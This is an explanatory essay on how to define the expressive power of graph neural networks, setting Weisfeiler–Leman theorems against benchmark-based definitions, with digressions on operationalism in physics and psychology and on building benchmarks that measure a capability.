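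The same reasoning shows a slip in the audit. A network no more expressive than k-WL gives the same answer for all graphs that k-WL can't separate. If there are m such graphs, each with a different label, the network can be right about at most one, so its best accuracy is 1/m, not the 0% that Subramonian and colleagues conclude. For example, if the labels are "one piece" for the six-node cycle and "two pieces" for the triangles, it can score 50%. Their broader point still holds, since 1/m shrinks towards zero as m grows.

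The lookup table comes from *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need* (Zopf, 2022), which covers 11 graph datasets. On the five datasets that both papers studied, the three-round ceilings agree exactly. Zopf also tested whether the ceilings depended on node features, such as atom types. When he removed these features from six datasets, the three-round ceilings were still at least 96.8%, so the table could classify nearly all of those graphs from structure alone.

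But the table is built using the labels of the graphs on which it is scored, which gives it an unfair advantage. If a structure occurs only once, the table stores the correct answer for it. In REDDIT-BINARY, 1,996 of the 2,000 graphs are unique, so a ceiling of 100% is unsurprising. Even with zero rounds and no node features, when the table can use only the number of nodes in each graph, Zopf reports ceilings of 86% on MUTAG and 84% on REDDIT-BINARY. A high ceiling therefore doesn't show that a network could learn anything useful for unseen graphs, although a low one does prove that a dataset lacks information.

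Zopf also trained one-layer networks to see how closely they could fit the datasets. GIN, the design that can match 1-WL, reached 99.5% on the protein dataset ENZYMES, but only 76% on COLLAB and 57% on REDDIT-M-5K, where the one-round ceilings are 98% and 100%. Something other than the 1-WL limit, such as the training procedure, limited these networks. GIN also fitted MUTAG perfectly although the one-round ceiling was 95.74%, which should be impossible if the network and the table had the same information.

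### Structure, labels and trained networks

Subramonian and colleagues also measured how much a graph's structure reveals about its label. They used adjusted mutual information, which compares two ways of grouping the same items. It is 1 if the groupings are identical and about 0 if they match no better than chance. For the six graph collections, the score between grouping by isomorphism and grouping by label was close to 0. They concluded that telling non-isomorphic graphs apart gives effectively no information about the labels.

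That conclusion is too strong for most of these datasets. If every graph is in its own group, the adjusted score is exactly 0 whatever the labels are, because shuffling the labels would leave the unadjusted score unchanged. REDDIT-BINARY and PROTEINS are close to this case, so their scores had to be near 0. The result means more for IMDB-MULTI, where many graphs share a structure and could also have shared a label.

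Another experiment compared 1-WL with what GIN learns. The researchers trained a four-layer GIN on each graph collection, then measured how similar its vectors were for pairs of graphs and how similar the graphs' 1-WL colours were after four rounds. On every collection except PTC_MR, the similarity of GIN's vectors was a better guide to whether two graphs had the same label. This is expected, since GIN trained on the labels and 1-WL never uses them. It is also consistent with the theorem, which requires only that graphs with identical colours get identical vectors. A trained network can give similar vectors to graphs that 1-WL separates, and should if they have the same label.

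### An irrelevant criterion or easy datasets?

Subramonian and colleagues suggest that k-WL may be the wrong measure for these tasks, or that the datasets may be too easy to show why it matters. The audit alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. If 1-WL already separates everything in a dataset, extra separating power can't help, just as a test of sums without carrying can't show whether carrying matters.

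To decide, researchers need tasks whose labels depend on structure that the 1-WL test cannot detect. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) gives the example of molecular properties that depend on counting rings. But for many node-classification problems, it attributes poor performance to a lack of data or to over-smoothing, in which repeated message passing makes the nodes' vectors too similar. It recommends checking whether expressive power limits performance on a task before using a more expressive model.

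On either reading, the audit weakens the argument of papers that used these datasets to show that more expressive architectures work better. If 1-WL fully separates a dataset, a more expressive network can't score higher on it by separating more graphs, so the gains need another explanation.

Defenders of k-WL can reply that it was meant to mark a limit that no amount of training can overcome, not to forecast accuracy. Such a limit can be correct and useful even if most tasks never reach it. Soeteman and ten Cate acknowledge that the success of graph networks also depends on whether training converges and whether the result generalizes. Morris, Frasca and colleagues (2024), in *Future Directions in the Theory of Graph Machine Learning*, credit the isomorphism approach with revealing the networks' ultimate limits, but object that its results are all-or-nothing. For example, three research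 groups independently designed networks with the power of 1-WL, and which one performs best varies from task to task. The paper also recommends studying the kinds of graph that matter in applications. Most molecules have planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges, whereas k-WL results usually concern all possible graphs.

The reply is right about the theorems, but some researchers also use them to predict performance on real tasks. A researcher who claims an architecture will do better on those tasks because it can distinguish graphs that 1-WL cannot needs separate evidence for that prediction.

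### When more expressive power helps or hurts

Learning theory gives a reason to expect harm, because a model that can separate more graphs can also memorise more arbitrary labels. In *Rademacher Meets Colors*, Carrasco, Deberaldini Netto and colleagues (2025) quantify this using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best function available to a network can match random labels of +1 and −1. For outputs between −1 and 1, they prove that this complexity is at most √(p/m), where m is the number of graphs in the sample and p is the number of groups that 1-WL finds among them.

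The network must give every graph in a group the same output. For a group of μ graphs, the network's best agreement with their random labels is the absolute value of the labels' sum, which averages at most √μ. Adding these terms over p groups with m graphs in total gives at most √(pm), and dividing by m gives √(p/m). A stronger test can only split groups further, so p stays the same or rises, and the guarantee stays the same or weakens.

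This is an upper bound on the complexity, so a weaker guarantee doesn't mean that a network will make more errors. The bound is about 0.73 for IMDB-BINARY and almost exactly 1, the highest possible complexity, for REDDIT-BINARY. On both datasets 1-WL already finds every distinct structure, so moving to 3-WL wouldn't change p. The bound therefore can't explain why a more expressive network does better or worse on them. Carrasco and colleagues left experiments to future work.

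*Weisfeiler–Leman at the margin* (Franks, Morris and colleagues, 2024) shows that separating graphs can be useless for prediction. It proves that, for some data distributions, 1-WL separates every pair of graphs with different labels, yet no classifier can beat chance outside the training set. This would happen if each structure's label were assigned by a coin toss. A network could memorize the training labels but would do no better than chance on structures it had not seen.

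The same paper also identifies conditions under which more expressive power helps. It treats each graph as a point in space, with all the points inside a ball of radius r and a gap of at least 2λ between the two classes. For classifiers that keep this gap, the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points they can label in every possible way, grows in proportion to r²/λ². A lower value gives a better guarantee. If adding counts of small patterns doubles the gap without enlarging the ball, the bound falls to a quarter. Extra information can therefore help even when 1-WL already separates all the graphs, if it moves the classes further apart relative to the spread of the data.

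Maskey, Paolino and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Representational Learning*, tested how expressive power affects performance on a task with a known answer. They generated random graphs, counted the cycles of three and four nodes in each, and labelled each graph by whether its total was above or below the median. They trained seven architectures, listed here from least to most expressive, with results for one family of random graphs.

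| Architecture | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain message passing | 84.9% |
| With counts of 3-node cycles | 86.6% |
| With counts of cycles up to 4 nodes | 97.9% |
| With counts of cycles up to 7 nodes | 96.6% |
| Subgraph network | 86.2% |
| Local 2-GNN | 85.4% |
| Local folklore 2-GNN | 84.5% |

The network whose extra information matched the rule behind the labels performed best. The most expressive network did no better than plain message passing, and the difference between them was within the variation across runs. Too much expressive power therefore hurt performance here only in comparison with the matched design.

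Every network in the table, including plain message passing, got more than 99% of its training graphs right. A message-passing network can't beat the 1-WL lookup table on the same graphs, so the lookup table's ceiling on those graphs must also be above 99%. An audit like Zopf's would have found 1-WL sufficient for this task, but supplying the right cycle counts raised test accuracy by 13 points. Zopf's ceilings therefore don't establish his conclusion that limited expressive power doesn't limit generalization in practice. They show that 1-WL separates enough graphs to fit the data, but structural information beyond 1-WL could still make the pattern easier to learn. The k-WL hierarchy doesn't identify the best network either, since it places the local folklore 2-GNN above plain message passing and the two performed alike.

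Maskey and colleagues explain the results with a bound that has two parts. One grows with the model's complexity, and the other with the distance between test graphs and the nearest training graphs, measured by the structural features that the network uses. Extra features unrelated to the labels can increase both. The bound is around 10,000 for a quantity that can't exceed 1, so it is far too loose to predict an error rate, although earlier bounds were often around 10^16. Applying it also requires knowing which structural features the labels depend on. The researchers knew this for the cycle task because they had written the labelling rule, but the relevant features are often unknown for real datasets.

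## Deciding whether to define the property by tasks instead

When a formal criterion fits a property poorly, researchers can look for a better criterion or define the property by performance on tasks. Subramonian and colleagues recommend the second option and propose calling a graph neural network expressive for a given task if it scores well on a benchmark for that task.

To apply this definition, researchers have to choose a task, a benchmark for it and a score that counts as good performance. A network could then be expressive for finding shortest paths but not for counting triangles. Subramonian and colleagues want task-based definitions to complement formal ones, which they credit with developing mathematical thinking and guiding research into poorly understood properties. They also point out that some researchers already work this way. The CLRS benchmark, for example, tests graph networks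 on algorithmic problems such as shortest paths.

### Three arguments for the proposal

Subramonian and colleagues argue that benchmark definitions are task-driven, practical and trustworthy.

Part of what they mean by "task-driven" is that people will disagree less about expressive power once it refers to a specific task. An edit-distance benchmark would suit practitioners who want similar graphs to have similar representations, and an isomorphism benchmark would suit those who only want to tell graphs apart. But the two groups could still disagree about which benchmark deserves the name "expressive power", and nobody could call one architecture more expressive than another without naming the task. They also expect benchmark measurements to agree better with the accepted measurements for a task, which is bound to happen because the benchmark would use one of them.

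The practical argument for using tasks is that a benchmark score reflects everything that affects a network's performance, including its training and the structure of the data, whereas k-WL covers only the architecture. That is true, but in the audit of k-WL this narrow scope was a strength, because it excludes anything irrelevant to expressive power. A benchmark score lacks this strength, since a better learning rate can raise the score without making the network more expressive.

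Subramonian and colleagues add that measuring expressive power by benchmark ensures that higher measured power goes with better task performance. If the measurement is performance on the task's benchmark, this is true by definition, so it isn't evidence for the proposal. Defining expressive power as training speed would likewise ensure that more expressive networks train faster. The claim would support the proposal better if the benchmark score also predicted something else, such as performance on data from another source. The same paper lists reasons why it might not, including noisy data, a lack of variety and metrics that fit the task badly.

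The claim that benchmarks promote generalization is stronger, because a benchmark normally tests networks on graphs they haven't seen. In the cycle-counting experiment by Maskey and colleagues, the network that received the relevant cycle counts did much better on test graphs than the most expressive one. This matters to a user choosing between them, but both networks had fitted their training graphs almost perfectly, so the difference was in generalization. Calling it a difference in expressive power would merge two properties that the surveyed practitioners rated separately.

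Finally, the proposal is meant to encourage researchers to test for trade-offs between expressive power and robustness, fairness or privacy. Such tests are worth running, but they don't require a new definition. Subramonian and colleagues found one possible trade-off using 1-WL itself. In a network of 30,000 credit-card customers, three rounds of 1-WL gave almost 98% of the customers a unique colour, which the researchers regard as a privacy risk.

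### The appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem

Subramonian and colleagues decline to suggest a formal replacement for k-WL. They argue, in the spirit of the No Free Lunch theorem, that another universal criterion wouldn't fix k-WL's problems.

The theorem, which David Wolpert proved for machine learning in the 1990s, concerns averages over all possible problems. Suppose an algorithm has seen the labels of some graphs and must guess whether the label of a new one is "yes" or "no". Exactly half of the possible labellings that match the labels seen so far give the new graph a "yes", so either guess is right in half of them. Averaged over all possible labellings, no learning algorithm does better than any other on unseen graphs.

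This is at best an analogy, because the theorem is about predicting labels and k-WL doesn't predict any. A message-passing network can't distinguish a six-node cycle from two triangles, whatever labels the two graphs are given. If the theorem did count against universal criteria, it would also count against drawing any general conclusion from a benchmark, since a high score on one task doesn't guarantee a good average over all the others.

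The analogy gives some support to defining expressive power relative to a task, but a formal criterion can do that too. One example is the ability to count all cycles of up to seven nodes, which Gai and colleagues established for spectral networks. Someone who finds k-WL too general can therefore look for a theorem about the task they care about instead of turning to benchmarks.

### From an architecture to a trained model

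The usual formal definition describes an architecture, but a benchmark can only score a network with the parameters from a particular training run. Subramonian and colleagues trained GIN for their audit with four layers of 64 units each, 100 passes through the data and an initial learning rate of 0.01, and they repeated the training with ten random seeds. Changing any of these could change GIN's score and therefore, under a benchmark definition, whether GIN is expressive.

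Researchers who still want to describe the architecture must choose among its average run, its best run and the best result any training method could achieve. Only the last comes close to the formal meaning, but nobody can measure it.

A benchmark also can't establish that something is impossible. Subramonian and colleagues cite proofs that, to detect or verify subgraphs in some graphs, a network needs a depth or width that depends on the number of nodes. A network of fixed size will therefore fail on some large enough graph. It might still get a perfect score on a benchmark whose graphs have at most 100 nodes, and so qualify as expressive for the task.

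Researchers can avoid these losses by keeping the theorems alongside the benchmarks, as Subramonian and colleagues intend. But "expressive" then has two meanings, and a network can fit one but not the other. Physicists and psychologists had the same difficulty a century ago.

### Length and intelligence

In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Percy Bridgman (1927) argued that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations", a view that became known as operationalism. Bridgman was a Harvard physicist whose experiments produced pressures too high for any existing gauge, which gave him practical reasons to ask what a quantity means when nobody can measure it. He also had Einstein's theory of relativity in mind. Physicists had assumed that any two events either were or weren't simultaneous, without asking how an observer would find out. Einstein asked this and showed that the answer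 depends on how the observer is moving.

Bridgman's main example was length. To measure a house, we count how many times a rod fits along it. To measure a large piece of land, surveyors measure one line with a tape and work out the other distances from angles between lines of sight, which assumes that light travels in straight lines. To find the distance between layers of atoms in a crystal, about 3 × 10⁻⁸ cm, physicists put X-ray measurements into an equation from the wave theory of light. In Bridgman's view, these different operations define different concepts, which strictly ought to have different names. People use one name because it is convenient and because, where two procedures both work, their results agree as far as anyone can tell.

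He also held that a concept has no meaning where nobody can carry out its operations, and that statements about such cases are extrapolations. This is a useful warning about benchmarks. If a benchmark contains only molecules with fewer than 50 atoms, a definition based on it does not cover proteins.

Four years before Bridgman's book, the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence in a similar way in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*: "Intelligence is what the tests test." He called the definition narrow and meant it as a starting point that psychologists would extend once further observation allowed it, though people often quote the line as if it were his whole position.

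Boring began extending his definition in the same article. People who do well on one intelligence test tend to do well on others, but not always. He explained this by supposing that each test measures a common factor, intelligence, together with some special ability such as arithmetic, and concluded that there is no test of pure intelligence. This goes beyond his opening definition, because if intelligence were whatever a test measured, every test would perfectly measure its own kind of intelligence.

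Boring also wished psychologists had chosen a more technical word than "intelligence". US Army testing had put the average American's "mental age" at about 14, which alarmed the public. The figure meant only that test scores stopped improving at around that age, while knowledge and skill presumably went on growing. Some competent army surgeons had low scores. "Expressive" carries a similar risk, since readers who see a network with a high benchmark score described this way may assume it can represent more functions than its rivals.

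### Does every new procedure create a new concept?

If a procedure defines a concept, a new procedure defines a new concept. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that this would give science endlessly many concepts of length and temperature, when one of its aims is a simple, unified account of the world. Benchmarks would multiply concepts even faster, because researchers often correct them, extend them or divide the data differently. On a strict reading, each new version would define another kind of expressive power, so results from before and after a correction would concern different properties.

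According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman wanted scientists to treat two procedures as measuring different things until they had evidence that both measured the same thing. If the results agreed wherever both procedures applied, scientists could consider whether the two shared a single concept, though he remained wary even then. Researchers could compare two graph benchmarks this way by running the same networks on both.

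In the 1950s, psychologists used several operations for one concept. Green objects in *Operationism again* that several operations can measure the same concept only if the concept is distinct from them. This seems right, because if a concept were only a procedure, two procedures would have nothing in common to measure.

The encyclopedia entry, by Hasok Chang, uses the history of temperature to show what else a concept can contain. In the 18th century, the potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the heat of his kilns, which were hot enough to boil mercury and melt glass. He based a scale on how much pieces of clay shrank and later converted it to Fahrenheit, which gave 21,877°F for one furnace. The chemist John Frederic Daniell didn't believe Wedgwood's figures. Anyone who worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red, but the converted scale put its melting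 point at four and a half times the temperature of red heat.

Daniell made this criticism without a settled theory of temperature. He relied on ordinary knowledge about heating, for example, that burning more fuel makes things hotter. This knowledge applied both to kilns and to everyday temperatures, so people could extend the concept of temperature to a new range without treating it as a different concept.

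Graph networks can be checked in a similar way. If a network can count cycles, its count should go up when an added edge completes a cycle, and it should be zero for every tree. If a network passes these checks on two cycle-counting benchmarks, even if their graphs are very different, that is better evidence that the benchmarks measure the same ability than similar scores alone would be.

### Can a measurement be wrong?

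If "temperature" had meant only a reading on Wedgwood's scale, Daniell could not have said that the scale was wrong. In *Operationalism*, Gillies (1972) pointed out that on the most extreme version of operationalism there is no point in asking whether a method of measurement is valid, because a method that defines the concept is automatically valid.

If expressive power is defined as whatever a procedure measures, no one can show that the procedure measures it badly. Had the field defined it by comparison with k-WL, the audit could not have found k-WL invalid, and the same would be true of a benchmark that replaced k-WL as the definition. Yet Subramonian and colleagues tell benchmark builders to ask what kinds of validity a benchmark may lack, and what a very high score would show about a network's expressive power. These questions make sense only if expressive power is something other than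 the score, so their proposal is more convincing as advice about measurement than as a definition.

Bridgman backed away from the extreme version. In 1938 he admitted that equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context", and said that to know what he meant by a term, one must know the conditions under which he would use it. Measuring is only one occasion for using a word. By 1953 he was complaining that he had created "a Frankenstein", and he disliked the word "operationalism".

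Bridgman counted mental operations as well as laboratory ones from the start, and he later spoke of "paper-and-pencil" operations such as calculations. By this standard, a proof that compares an architecture with k-WL is also an operation, so operationalism gives no reason to prefer benchmarks to theorems. The physicist Henry Margenau argued that the doctrine is trivial if paper-and-pencil work counts, because almost any concept then passes, and too restrictive if only laboratory procedures count.

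The historian and philosopher Uljana Feest defends a more modest use of operational definitions. *Operationism in psychology* (Feest, 2005) argues that scientists who offered them were "partially and temporarily specifying their usage of certain concepts". The psychologist Edward Tolman, for instance, measured hunger in rats by the time since their last meal. He didn't deny that hunger was a feeling, but he needed something he could control in experiments. Feest's later book uses memory as its main example. In *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*, she told Sutton (2025) that researchers first identified implicit memory through priming tests, in which an earlier experience affects someone's response even if they don't consciously recall it. The tests let researchers study something they did not yet understand well.

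A benchmark can serve as a provisional definition of this kind. Researchers agree to treat a high score as a sign of the capability for now, and change the benchmark if the score conflicts with other evidence. This answers both objections, because several benchmarks can then be signs of one capability and any of them can be wrong. But a high score no longer proves that a model has the capability.

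### Claims about capabilities that could be false

Schlangen examines a related problem in research on language. People who introduce a new task usually argue that a system must have certain capabilities to do it well, and he ranks these arguments by how precisely they specify the capabilities. The lowest-ranked argument claims only that task T involves the capability to do task T, which is true of any task and therefore uninformative. A claim that the task involves working out the grammatical structure of a sentence is more useful, because it could be false.

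The benchmark definition of expressive power is near the bottom of this ranking. Under it, "this network is expressive for task T" means little more than that the network did well on a benchmark for T. The claim has some content, since it could be false if the benchmark represents T badly, but it doesn't identify the ability that helped the network succeed. A claim such as "this network succeeds because it can count four-node cycles" identifies that ability, and researchers could refute it by finding graphs whose four-node cycles the network miscounts.

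Such a claim should also lead to predictions about other data and other tasks. If a model has learned a task from one dataset, Schlangen expects it to do well on a second dataset that represents the same task differently. A similar type of model should also learn other tasks that involve similar capabilities. For the graph network, researchers could train it on random graphs and test it on molecules, then try a different task that depends on four-node cycles. Success would support the claim about counting, while failure would suggest that the network had learned something peculiar to the first benchmark.

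In his earlier paper, Schlangen also asks whether the capability is separable, so that researchers can model it without harming the model's other capabilities, and whether the task is exhaustive, meaning that it brings out everything the capability involves. Often the evidence supports only "the capability as this task requires it", which gives little reason to expect success on other tasks. For example, a network might count four-node cycles well enough to determine whether a graph has more than the median number but be unable to give the exact number.

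Schlangen also notes that an intelligence test examines somebody who has already developed their abilities, whereas a typical language benchmark in 2020 supplied the training examples as well as the test. He therefore thinks researchers should ask how far an algorithm can learn a capability from a given dataset, instead of whether a system possesses it. Most of the graph benchmarks described earlier work the same way, so a high score on them is evidence about what an architecture can learn from that data.

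### Success on single queries and on groups of items

Two proposals from 2026 define the capabilities of language models without relying on a benchmark's total score. Both arose from practical questions about training.

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) define capability by the probability that a model answers a particular query correctly. They asked whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, gives it new capabilities or only brings out ones it already has. Their definition sorts queries into three groups.

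| Probability of a correct answer | Status of the query | Reason for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.125 | Feasible | Eight attempts give at least one correct answer on average |
| From about 0.023 to 0.125 | Transitional | Between the two thresholds |
| Below about 0.023 | Null: the model lacks the capability | If 128 attempts all fail, the true rate is probably below 3/128 |

Suppose a problem has five steps and the model gets each step right 30% of the time, so every step is feasible. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all five right is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, which puts the whole problem in the null group. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the chance rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and the whole problem becomes feasible. Wang and colleagues count this as a new capability, even though the model could already do every step.

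To test this explanation, they trained models on single operations in four artificial algebraic systems and tested them on problems with two to five operations. Success on the longer problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the individual steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

But whether the capability is new depends on the threshold. A model with a success rate of 0.24% would have about a 91% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. Somebody willing to pay for 1,000 attempts, and able to recognise a correct answer, could reasonably say that the capability was there before training. The threshold for "feasible" is also not very demanding. A model would meet it for two-digit addition if it got each of the 10,000 sums right only one time in eight. Even with eight attempts, it would have only a 66% chance of getting a given sum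 right at least once. The definition suits problems where a program can check the answers and pick out a correct one, but it doesn't suit a calculator.

Working query by query can reveal losses that don't show up in an average. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could raise a model's overall performance while making it worse at particular problems, including some single-step ones.

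Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, group test items into "capability slices" because they consider a single item too noisy to reveal a capability and a whole benchmark too mixed. The items in a slice have similar background information and the same type of task, and they require the same operations and answer format. One slice might contain questions that require combining evidence from several paragraphs into a short answer. They define a capability as a model's stable pattern of performance across one or more slices. A slice can include items from different benchmarks.

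An example from Li and colleagues shows why the form of the answer matters. After further training, a model's score on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by 47% to 25.14. Under a benchmark definition, the model had lost much of its ability to reason. Li and colleagues found that it often gave the correct answer and then kept writing, because a mistake in the training setup had stopped it from learning when to end its output. After they corrected the mistake, the score rose to 66.44 with the same training data, higher than before the extra training.

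The two definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Li and colleagues also trained a model on examples chosen to address its weaknesses in mathematics. Of the 30 problems in the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, the number it solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from zero to eight. They treat this as progress on a diagnosed weakness. But one success in 128 attempts is a rate of 0.8%, so by Wang and colleagues' thresholds the model may still lack the capability to solve some of those eight.

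Both proposals still require choices. Wang and colleagues had to choose how many attempts a model gets, and the results of slicing depend on how people label the items. But these choices are easier to examine and dispute than those behind a single benchmark score.

### What speaks for each choice

A formal criterion is the better choice for claims about every possible input or every possible way of training a network. If a chemist knows that a molecule's label depends on a difference in ring structure that 1-WL can't detect, the theorem rules out ordinary message passing on structure alone before anyone trains a network. A formal criterion also lets researchers compare architectures without worrying that one had a better training recipe. However, it only works for properties that someone can state exactly, and it may have little to do with performance. The surveyed practitioners rated measures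 of expressive power an average of only 3.4 out of 6 for how informative they are about performance in real applications.

Tasks are the better choice when nobody can state the condition exactly, as with translation, or when people need to choose between finished systems. A hospital comparing two trained networks needs to know how many errors each makes on cases like its own, and it can't learn that from a theorem about their architectures. Tasks are also useful when researchers have only a vague idea of a capability and need something to measure before they can improve the definition.

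Researchers can often report a theorem and a benchmark score together under separate names. "At least as powerful as 1-WL" and "97.9% on the cycle-counting test" are both clear without the word "expressive". If researchers want to use a more general word based on a benchmark, they should say what the word implies about other data and tasks, and test those predictions.

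## Building a benchmark that is fit to define a capability

If a benchmark defines a capability, its builders' choices become part of the definition, including those made for convenience. Two frameworks can help builders choose more carefully. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues, 2023) provides questions for builders of language benchmarks, which Subramonian and colleagues adapted for expressive power in the audit of k-WL. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024), short for evidence-centred benchmark design, borrows from educational testing, where designers treat an exam as a way to collect evidence about what students can do.

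*It Takes Two to Tango* separates two reasons for distrusting a benchmark. Critics may disagree with its builders about what the task is, or they may agree about the task but think the benchmark measures it badly. The builders of MNLI, a sentence-entailment benchmark, thought models should handle many genres of text and faulted the older SNLI for drawing its sentences from only one. Someone who doesn't think the task requires handling many genres has no reason to share that complaint. Critics of automatic translation scores, by contrast, often agree with everyone else that the scores should match human judgement, so a better metric would satisfy them.

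In a survey for the same paper, 46 practitioners, mostly academics, rated eight language tasks. They tended to think better of the benchmarks for tasks they considered clearly defined. Translation was an exception, because they found the task fairly clear but its metrics poor.

### Describing the task and naming the capabilities

Liu and colleagues want builders to begin by deciding which systems the benchmark will test, who will use the results, and for what. A benchmark for comparing architectures should supply training data, so that every architecture learns from the same examples. A benchmark for choosing a finished product should contain cases like the buyer's own.

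The next step is to describe the task in words. Subramonian and colleagues give an example small enough to follow through the later steps. A clique is a set of nodes in a graph in which every two nodes share an edge, and it is maximal if no other node shares an edge with all its members. The task is to count the maximal cliques that have exactly four nodes, all purple.

Even this description can be applied in two ways. If a green node shares an edge with every member of a purple four-node clique, the five nodes form a larger clique, so the purple one isn't maximal and doesn't count. Somebody who deleted the green nodes before looking for cliques would count it. The builders should settle such cases before they compute any labels.

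Another guiding question is how people might dispute the correct answers. Nobody can dispute a clique count once the wording is exact, but competent readers disagree about whether some sentences follow from others. Even so, only one label per sentence pair counts as correct in SNLI and MNLI.

Builders should also say which methods they consider acceptable. Some researchers expect a reading-comprehension model to work out what each pronoun refers to, and many object if a model succeeds by exploiting quirks in how annotators wrote the items. The score depends only on the answers, so builders who care about the method need items that an unacceptable method would get wrong.

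They can then name the capabilities they think the task needs. To count purple four-node cliques, a network arguably has to read colours, recognise four nodes that all share edges, and check that no fifth node belongs to the same clique. Each of these claims could be false, but they can use each one to choose items for the benchmark. For example, if the network has to check for a fifth node, the benchmark should include graphs with five-node cliques.

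Benchmarks for the same task are often presented as tests of different capabilities. For example, the summarisation benchmark XSum was presented as a test of whether models can produce new wording and handle various subjects, while CNN/Daily Mail, also for summarisation, was presented as a test of whether models have knowledge from outside the benchmark. A model could therefore be "good at summarisation" in one sense and not in the other.

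A popular benchmark can also change how people understand the task. *It Takes Two to Tango* suggests that SQuAD led researchers, who had thought of question answering as an open-ended search for information, to think of it as reading comprehension. The guiding questions therefore include whether a benchmark's builders leave room for other ideas of the task.

### Collecting items and checking them

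Builders need to collect items by a rule that other people could follow. For clique counting, the rule could be a program that generates random graphs of a certain kind. The labels are easy to verify because a computer can check every set of four nodes, and a 28-node graph has only 20,475 such sets. Human annotators' labels are harder to verify. *It Takes Two to Tango* cites studies that found wrong or incomplete answers in question-answering benchmarks and wrong reference translations in translation benchmarks.

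An item can also be accurate but unsuitable. Liu and colleagues mention a social-stereotype benchmark with an item stating that Afghanistan borders Pakistan and that most people there are Muslim. Both statements are true, so a model that prefers them isn't showing a harmful stereotype.

The hardest step is to argue that the items represent the task. Suppose the program builds every graph from seven separate four-node cliques, three of them all purple and four with two purple nodes and two green ones. The correct answer is 3. A network that can recognise only triangles (three-node cliques) can still find it by counting the all-purple triangles and dividing by four. Each purple clique contains four of these triangles, so the three contain 12, and the mixed cliques contain none because they have only two purple nodes each.

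The same trick works on any graph in which every maximal clique has four nodes, no two of these cliques share a triangle, and no clique has exactly three purple nodes. Subramonian and colleagues write that the network would output "4 times" the number of triangles, but the factor should be one quarter; multiplying by four would give 48.

The shortcut fails on a single purple clique of five nodes. The clique contains 10 triangles, so the network outputs 2.5, but the correct answer is 0 because the only maximal clique has five nodes. The shortcut also fails on two purple four-node cliques that share a triangle. They contain seven triangles between them, so the network outputs 1.75 instead of 2. Builders who want to argue that a dataset represents its task therefore have to think of other ways to reach the right answers and include items on which those ways fail.

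### Hiding part of the input

Researchers can look for some shortcuts with a partial-input test, which hides part of the input and measures how well a model still does. Schlangen imagines a benchmark of statements about pictures in which the true statements are exactly those that mention giraffes. A model could answer perfectly without the pictures. In a real case, models given only the questions did competitively on an early large dataset of questions about images, and other researchers then built a less biased version.

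Researchers can test a graph benchmark for shortcuts by hiding the node features or the edges. If the task needs the hidden information but a model does well without it, the benchmark contains a shortcut. Zopf's lookup tables that used only the number of nodes were in effect a severe version of this test. But Subramonian and colleagues point out that a model given the full input may still use all of it, so the test reveals a weakness in the benchmark without showing that any particular model exploits it.

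A low score on partial input is weaker evidence, as the seven-clique graph shows.

| What the network sees | What it might calculate | Output | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours only | 20 purple nodes ÷ 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Edges only | 28 triangles ÷ 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Colours and edges | 12 purple triangles ÷ 4 | 3 | 3 |

The network fails both partial-input tests, which correctly suggests that it needs colours and edges to do well. With both, it gets a perfect score without checking for a four-node clique. Because this shortcut uses both kinds of information, exposing it requires different graphs rather than hiding more of the input.

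### Choosing the metric, the pass mark and the settings

Adding a few revealing items doesn't help if the scoring rule lets a model fail them and still pass. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 graphs, ten of which are a single purple five-node clique. The triangle-counting network gets those ten wrong and the other 990 right, so it scores 99% for exact answers and meets a pass mark of 99%. If the metric were the average size of the error, the network would look even better, with an error of 0.025 cliques per graph. The builders could instead report the score on each kind of graph separately, or require a pass on every kind.

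Wrong labels limit how high the pass mark can sensibly be. If 2% of the labels are wrong, a system that always gives the true answer scores 98%. It would fail a benchmark with a pass mark of 99%, while a system that reproduces the annotators' mistakes could pass.

Poorly chosen settings may make a benchmark measure something other than the intended capability. Liu and colleagues give the example of language models that respond badly to certain prompt formats, so their low scores may be weak evidence about the capability. If builders leave settings open, such as the number of layers in a graph network, each research team will define the capability a little differently.

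Liu and colleagues turn the process into a worksheet of 20 questions. Builders start with the benchmark's intended use. Then, for each of five parts of the design, they describe their choice, justify it and offer evidence that it works. The researchers tried the worksheet on three language benchmarks: BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that people really asked; SuperGLUE, a collection of eight datasets; and HELM, a larger collection that includes BoolQ.

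| Part of the design | What the builders decide | A problem in an existing benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Who will use the results, and how | HELM's builders leave users to decide how to interpret and use the scores |
| Capability | What the benchmark measures | SuperGLUE's builders don't explain how causal reasoning contributes to general language understanding |
| Content | Which items are available | HELM's builders reuse BoolQ to measure social bias without saying why it is suitable |
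| Adaptation | How to train, instruct or prompt the models | BoolQ's and SuperGLUE's builders leave this to users |
| Assembly | Which of the available items to use | HELM's builders take at most 1,000 items per dataset but don't say exactly how they choose them |
| Evidence | How to score answers and combine the scores | Builders often justify a metric only by saying that it is standard |

The benchmarks' builders described their choices more often than they justified them, and rarely gathered evidence that the choices worked. Liu and colleagues read only the papers that introduced each benchmark, so some of the missing reasons may exist elsewhere. There is little evidence yet that answering such questions produces better benchmarks, and *It Takes Two to Tango* acknowledges that nobody had explicitly tested its list.

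### CLRS: testing whether networks can learn algorithms

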